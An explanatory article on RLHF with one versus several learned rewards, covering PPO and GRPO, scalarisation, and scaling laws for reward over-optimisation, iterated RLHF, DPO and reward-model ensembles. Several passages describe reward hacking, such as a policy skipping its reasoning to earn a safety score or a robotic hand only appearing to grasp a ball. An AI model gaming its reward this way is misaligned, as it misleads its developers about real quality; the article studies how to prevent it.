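# Training a language model against one learned reward or several: over-optimisation, stability and cost

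## What is being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers show people several answers to the same prompt and ask which is best, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response.

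The simplest setup trains one policy against one learned score. Many developers now use several scores in the same training process, for helpfulness, safety, correctness, format or length, and some train a separate policy for each score. These approaches may differ in how far training can raise a score before real quality drops, how reliably training works, and how much the system costs to build and run.

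The running example is an assistant scored on helpfulness and on safety. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the two scores conflict, in which a user asks for help lowering their taxes. The assistant could recommend tax evasion, which would lower the bill but is illegal. It could instead suggest moving to a country with lower taxes, which is harmless but useless to most people.

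### The standard pipeline

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses, and the model learned to imitate them from about 13,000 training prompts. Formally, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

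$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Training does not use a reward at this stage. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response a person wrote for it, $D$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that collection. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$.

In the second step contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with parameters $\phi$, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry formula connects that number to human choices:

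$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the comparisons, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the labeller's choice.

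Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes no predictions. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their scores so that the human-written responses averaged zero. The meaning of a point also depends on the question the labellers answered. One point of helpfulness corresponds to certain odds in a judgement about helpfulness, and one point of safety corresponds to the same odds in a judgement about safety, but the mathematics does not make them equally valuable. Anyone who adds the two scores has to decide how much weight to give each.

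The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In this step $D$ contains only prompts, and the policy generates the responses $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from step one. The logarithm is positive when a response is more likely under the policy than under the reference policy. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. If training has made a response ten times more likely, the penalty on it is about $2.3\beta$.

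When a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, the conflict between them remains, but it is handled in the labelling instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned to predict judgements that already contained the trade-off.

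### From a score to an update

Reinforcement-learning algorithms train the model on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected, rather than directly on the raw reward. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the update. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate the expected score.

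Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains an extra network, the value network, to predict the reward. A standard PPO run therefore involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value network. PPO also limits each update. It takes the ratio of a piece of text's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), maximising the objective without such a limit would lead to too large a change in the policy.

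Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy and brings a substantial memory and computing burden. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and uses the group as its own yardstick. The advantage of response $i$ is

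$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. Suppose three answers to the tax question score 1, 3 and 5. The mean is 3, the sample standard deviation is 2, and the advantages are −1, 0 and +1. Scores of 10, 30 and 50 would give exactly the same advantages. That indifference to scale is convenient with one reward, but when the $r_i$ are sums of several rewards it can erase differences between responses.

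GRPO needs three networks: a policy, a reference model and a reward model. In both GRPO and PPO, each additional learned reward normally adds another network, unless several rewards share one, while a reward computed by a simple rule adds none. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty affects the advantage, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term and computes the advantage from the rewards alone.

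### How many rewards, and how many policies?

The number of policies trained is independent of the number of rewards, so "single-policy" training can use several rewards. InstructGPT was a single policy trained on one reward. The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was also a single policy, but it was trained on several rewards. The model in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) was derived from several policies trained on different rewards.

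| | One policy | Several policies |
|---|---|---|
| **One reward** | An InstructGPT model, with one learned preference score | The three sizes of InstructGPT, with the same kind of score |
| **Several rewards** | DeepSeek-R1, with rules for correctness, format and language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety | MiMo-V2-Flash, with a specialist policy per domain and one final student |

DeepSeek-R1 is a clear example of using several rewards to train one policy with a single set of parameters. For mathematics, code and logic, training used the sum of two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for correct format. For general questions, it used a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A further reward measured the share of words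 in the intended language.

Each general prompt in DeepSeek-R1 belonged to either the helpfulness data or the safety data, and its response received only the matching score. The two goals could still compete because they shared a network, but they were never combined in the score of a single response. A system that adds helpfulness and safety scores for every response works differently, even though both systems count as "several rewards, one policy".

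The top right cell is of little interest as a design. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computing power and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable. The three policies were separate products rather than parts of one system. The cell also includes repeated runs of one recipe with different random seeds, which matter because researchers use them to measure reliability.

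Training separate policies with separate rewards has become common for frontier models. In the usual pipeline, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, developers train one specialist for mathematics, another for code and so on. A student model then writes its own responses, and the matching specialist supplies a target probability for each word or word fragment. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists behind one model. The motive, according to *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), is that joint training has to reconcile updates that may compete, while training on one domain after another risks making the result depend on the order. Users still get a single model, since the separate policies are used only in training.

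These pipelines mostly divide the work by subject and send each prompt to one specialist model. Helpfulness and safety are harder to separate because both apply to the same answer. Merging a math model with a coding model successfully is therefore only indirect evidence about merging a helpful policy with a cautious one.

### Ways of using several rewards

Five methods recur in the literature:

- With a weighted sum, the developer multiplies each component reward by a weight and adds the results, $R=w_1r_1+\dots+w_nr_n$.
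- With a constraint, the developer maximises one reward while holding another score within a limit, for instance as much helpfulness as possible with a harm score no higher than zero.
- With a gate, a response earns one reward only if it first meets a condition on another.
- With separate normalisation, the training code computes an advantage for each reward on its own and then adds the advantages.
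- With separate policies, the developer trains one policy per reward and combines the policies afterwards, by averaging their parameters or by distillation.

Current systems often mix them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, uses a weighted sum that gives 0.5 to a judge model's score of the content, 0.2 each to format and citations, and 0.1 to use of search. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of agents, uses a gate. An unfinished run gets a flat −0.5, and only a finished run goes to the judge. The standard example of a constraint is Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023). Paunova (2025) explains in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* that Safe RLHF raises the penalty for harm during training whenever harm exceeds the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed separate normalisation in *GDPO* as a fix for GRPO.

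Turning several rewards into one number is called scalarisation. The weighted sum is the simplest case, but *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) also counts changing weights, the Lagrangian treatment of constraints and separate normalisation as scalarisation. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the same point as a criticism. It argues that normalising rewards before adding them still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can still interfere with one another in the update. That seems right as a description, since each response ends up with one advantage whether normalisation comes before or after the sum. How much damage the interference does has to be measured in experiments.

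Instead of fixing one trade-off, researchers can map the possible ones. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no attainable policy dominates, so moving along it to gain helpfulness means losing some safety. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO on each goal alone and got widely different scores. The model started at 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. The policy trained only for helpfulness reached 9.52 and −11.77, and the one trained only for safety reached −7.21 and 13.05, so neither dominates the other. Their own method combines the gradients (the directions of parameter change that improve each objective) rather than the rewards. It reached 7.48 and 7.92, so it dominates the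 starting model but neither of the single-goal policies.

Changing the weights in a sum of rewards moves the result along the front, but if the front has a dent, no choice of weights will produce a result there. Mukherjee and colleagues address the case where nobody knows the right weights in advance. Their method trains a set of policies, five by default, to cover different parts of the front. The policies share one network except for the final layer, so it is unclear whether they count as one policy or several.

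### Ensembles and rubrics

A developer might train five reward models on the same helpfulness comparisons, with different random starting points, and average their scores. This ensemble is best counted as several rewards when the subject is cost, because it costs more to run than a single model, and as one when the subject is conflict between goals, because all five models estimate the same thing. Each model has its own errors, so the ensemble may also be harder to exploit than a single model. If the five disagree about an answer, at least some of them are wrong, and averaging is a sensible response. But if a helpfulness score and a safety score disagree about the tax-evasion answer, both may be right, and averaging them is a decision about how much each goal should count.

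*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the same logic to judges. It makes training data for its judge model by having several frontier models score each response criterion by criterion, then keeping the median score for each criterion, which reduces the noise from any one model. The criteria form a rubric, a list that a judge checks item by item. A rubric can describe one objective in finer detail or combine several different objectives, depending on its criteria.

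### What counts as better

Reward-model overfitting is a different failure from over-optimisation. It happens in the second step of the pipeline, before any reinforcement learning. The reward model learns quirks of its comparison data that do not hold for new responses, and a test on fresh comparisons reveals this. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training. They also tested whether their reward models generalised to new people, and found a small drop in accuracy. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose comparisons they had been trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labellers.

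Over-optimisation happens to the policy in the third step. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the gold reward is a trusted score that stands in for what people want. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, which experimenters have measured directly. It can happen even if the reward model did well on fresh comparisons, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in those comparisons. The KL penalty exists largely to slow that drift. DeepSeek-R1's developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their second stage, because they found that more could lead to reward hacking, where a policy earns reward by behaviour its designers did not want. Rule-based rewards can be hacked too. The reward in *RUBAS* subtracts 0.6 for an empty reasoning trace, since a policy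 might otherwise skip its reasoning as a shortcut to a good safety score.

Training is unstable, by contrast, when it fails to reach a good policy or reaches one only sometimes. Within a run, the score may collapse or swing. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO and a sum of two rewards, for correctness and for short answers, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. Such a fall is easy to tell from over-optimisation when there is a single reward, because over-optimisation keeps raising the training score, but with several rewards one can fall while the total rises, so researchers need to plot each reward as well as the total. They can see instability between runs only by repeating the same recipe, as Liu and colleagues did five times on a tool-use task, reporting the median and the spread.

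Cost covers the human or machine judgements behind each reward, the networks held in memory, the computing time, and the work of choosing weights and limits. One of these can grow without the others. For example, twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each would not fit on the accelerators used for Solar Open 2, so its developers kept copies in ordinary memory and swapped them in one at a time. But each prompt needed only one specialist, so the specialists' total computing during distillation did not depend on how many there were.

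## What happens when one policy is pushed hard against one learned reward?

The usual result is over-optimisation. Researchers had often seen it, but measuring it was expensive because tracking real quality through a training run takes many fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

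The researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each then served as a proxy reward. Scoring a response with the gold model cost almost nothing, so the researchers could track both rewards for as long as they wanted.

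They optimised against the proxies in two ways. The first was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The second was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means harder optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. (The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.)

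One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it rated a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-rated response was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

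### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold reward $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, separately for each method, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. The initial policy has a gold reward of zero by definition. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much real quality each unit of distance brings, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors eat into that gain.

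To find the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, set its slope, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, to zero. This gives

$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The reward is back at zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta$. That distance is $e\approx2.72$ times the distance of the peak, so the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times as large, whatever the coefficients. With invented coefficients $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the curve looks like this:

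| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 (peak) | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 15.00 | −1.25 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses about 5% of the achievable gain, and going to twice the ideal loses about 8%. But a developer who keeps training because the proxy reward is still climbing can end up with a worse policy than they started with. With two rewards, the corresponding problem is to find a proxy point for each.

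The best-of-n law has stronger support. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning law also extrapolated well from low to high KL divergence, but its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it is probably wrong very near the start of training. Gao and colleagues also tried forms with a finite slope there, but these fitted or extrapolated worse.

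### What moves the peak

Enlarging the reward model had the clearest benefit. In the PPO runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

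More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data. A single pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged.

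Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy's gold reward started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. They compared only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

Of Gao and colleagues' results, the one on the KL penalty most challenges standard practice, since RLHF uses the penalty largely to prevent over-optimisation. Raising the penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence. At any given divergence, though, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive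 to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and they mostly kept PPO's defaults. On their evidence, the penalty selects a point on the curve of gold reward against divergence, but showing that it can never improve the curve would take experiments with other settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation across algorithms. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. A KL limit that suits one algorithm may therefore be much too strict or too loose for another.

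These results measure departure from the gold model, itself a learned network of the same general design as the proxies. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out another source of error, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also doubt that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advise caution in extrapolating to systems that are.

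### Why accuracy on fresh comparisons does not rule it out

Two different things go wrong as the proxy reward rises. The simpler one is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for lucky errors, and true quality rises by only a fraction of the rise in the score:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

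If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of each increase in the proxy reward is a real gain in quality. Noise of this kind makes the proxy reward too optimistic, but it can't make real quality fall, because the real share of each increase is always positive.

Quality falls only if the proxy stops tracking gold in the region that optimisation moves the policy towards. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to failures like this.

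An overfitted reward model adds to both problems because it rewards the policy for something worthless, such as a phrase that happened to occur in many preferred answers. Fresh comparisons will expose that kind of error, but not the error about length, because longer answers really are better in fresh comparisons of the same kind.

Optimisation can also exploit an error that is too rare to lower the reward model's measured accuracy much. A reward model might be perfect except that it gives its highest score to a type of nonsense that the initial policy produces once in a thousand responses. About one comparison in 500 would include such a response, so the flaw would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n with $n=1{,}000$ would find at least one piece of nonsense, and choose it, on about 63% of prompts. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous still, because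 it makes rewarded responses more frequent, so the policy can learn to produce the nonsense every time.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to distribution shift, in which the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. It argues that standard RLHF may fail to reach an optimal policy even with unlimited training data. It proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current policy's responses, without new labels. This gave better results than standard PPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

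Accuracy on fresh comparisons still has some value. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and the amount of data they were trained on, but their models shared an architecture and a source of labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three other studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. A developer therefore has good reason to reject a reward model with low accuracy, but can't use high accuracy to judge how long it is safe to train.

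### Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Iterated RLHF is an obvious response to distribution shift. Developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, optimise again, and repeat. Under Gao and colleagues' law, if $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than after a single round covering $d$. If each round instead covered the distance that maximises gold reward, four rounds would bring four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues presented this as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, and it could hold only up to some number of rounds.

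Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied labels for 1,000 instructions per round. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. After the first round, pushing the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 drove its average gold reward below zero. When they restarted the policy from its supervised starting point each round, its average gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, well short of a fourfold gain, and some over-optimisation remained in every configuration.

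The best recipe pooled the comparisons from all rounds, so its last reward model had four times as many as its first. But the extra data was not the only thing that helped, because reward models trained on the latest 1,000 instructions alone also did much better than those of the first round. Comparisons of the current policy's responses are apparently more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original policy's responses.

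Results also depended on which policy each round started from. When a round continued from a policy that had already over-optimised, the policy could not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded the earlier training. Restarting is also one reason the fourfold prediction may not apply, because the distances don't accumulate if every round starts from the same model. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, a form of ensemble, brought no significant gain over using only the latest one.

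Wolf and colleagues criticise the usual test for over-optimisation, which compares the average proxy and gold rewards on held-out prompts. The averages can agree even when the two rewards disagree on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two rewards, the mismatch first shrank and then grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

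### Methods without a separate reward model

Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the fact that the best policy under the usual penalised objective has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta_{\text{KL}}\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses. Developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the policy to human comparisons directly. The policy then contains an implicit reward model.

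In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven penalty strengths for each. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data.

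The law for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any particular formula.

Larger models over-optimised less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly over-optimised at all. This need not contradict the finding that policy size barely matters, because in a direct method the policy is also the reward model, and a larger reward model helped in the PPO experiments.

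The mechanism also differs. PPO uses the reward model to score new responses throughout training, while direct methods in their standard form use only the responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that such data leaves most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, and the dataset might record one labeller preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two responses are equally likely. Their probabilities could be 50% each, but they could also both be 0%, with the third response, which no labeller judged, at 100%.

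As with separate reward models, predicting preferences well did not guarantee a high win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size. A variant of DPO that penalises length to correct for a known bias still over-optimised, perhaps even more strongly.

### How much more data can buy

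Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The derivation treats the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that stays within a KL budget of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data provides no information about any others. The best the policy can do is choose the best response it has data on, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. The lower of the two limits applies, so the KL budget should grow in step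 with $\log M$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The returns are meagre. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

To test this, the researchers used labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model to train proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each proxy could deliver on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm had a small but statistically significant advantage over the logarithm itself. The evidence that the peak grows about as slowly as a logarithm seems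 secure, but the square root is less certain.

The test by Aouad and colleagues has several limits. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the variety of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They trained no policy, and instead used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training. For 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 12.6, whereas the PPO policies in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues did well at KL divergences of 50 to 200 with far fewer comparisons. Because PPO uses so much more KL divergence for the same improvement, $\log M$ can't serve as a literal stopping point for it. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test. Their formula describes a ceiling that flattens out, and doesn't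 describe how fast quality falls once training goes too far.

### Limiting exposure to learned rewards in practice

Developers of large models can't plot a gold curve for every run, but they can instead use learned rewards sparingly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's developers used no neural reward models for mathematics, code and logic because they had observed reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also mention the expense of retraining reward models, which iterated RLHF requires. They trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards alone, and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final stage.

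In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, which used rule-based rewards, the KL penalty did little to limit how far the policy moved overall. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to movement since the last replacement. With this setup, limiting the number of steps guards against a flawed reward more directly than the penalty does.

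A short exposure to preference rewards may be enough for much of the benefit. Over the final stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on the similar ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Scores in mathematics and code mostly moved much less. Only the last 400 steps of the stage used preference rewards, after 1,300 steps without them, so the whole gain can't be credited to those rewards. ArenaHard also isn't a fully independent gold reward, because the developers used its prompt format to generate the preference data for their helpfulness reward model.

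The figure of 400 is specific to one policy and one set of reward models, and another developer could not derive it from the scaling laws. DeepSeek's developers regard the general problem as unsolved. For tasks such as writing, where they could not build a reliable reward, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

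## Do more reward models or criteria reduce over-optimisation?

A single score may hold too little information to train on safely. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human goals have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and training compresses them into a simple score. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then get the same score, and optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce.

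In their account, compression is only one of three causes, along with optimisation pressure and the way policies and evaluators adapt to each other over time. But if compression matters a great deal, replacing one learned score with several, or with a long list of criteria, should leave the policy fewer loopholes.

Several rewards are usually combined into one number per response, so extra rewards can reduce over-optimisation only by making that number more accurate for the responses the policy moves towards. Whether they do depends on the kind of error the single reward makes.

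### Several models of the same preference

The simplest way to add rewards is an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ that $k$ models give to a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(r_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

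The first is the plain average. The second uses only the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Some invented scores from five models, with $\lambda=0.5$, show how they differ:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
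| Nonsense that all five overrate | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

One faulty model is enough to give nonsense a higher average score than a good answer. The other two methods avoid this, but no method helps when all five models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the main proxies had 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. They started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initialisation of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to match roughly how often human labellers disagree.

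With best-of-n sampling up to $n=12{,}500$, neither worst-case nor uncertainty-penalised scoring over-optimised. Their final gold rewards were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Averaging the reward models' scores also did well with clean labels, but it over-optimised when labels were flipped.

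Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-penalised scoring with an ensemble reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the final policy was considerably worse.

The ensemble's gains remained when each proxy reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy, so the ensemble was not just a substitute for a bigger reward model. The gains also remained when the amount of comparison data changed.

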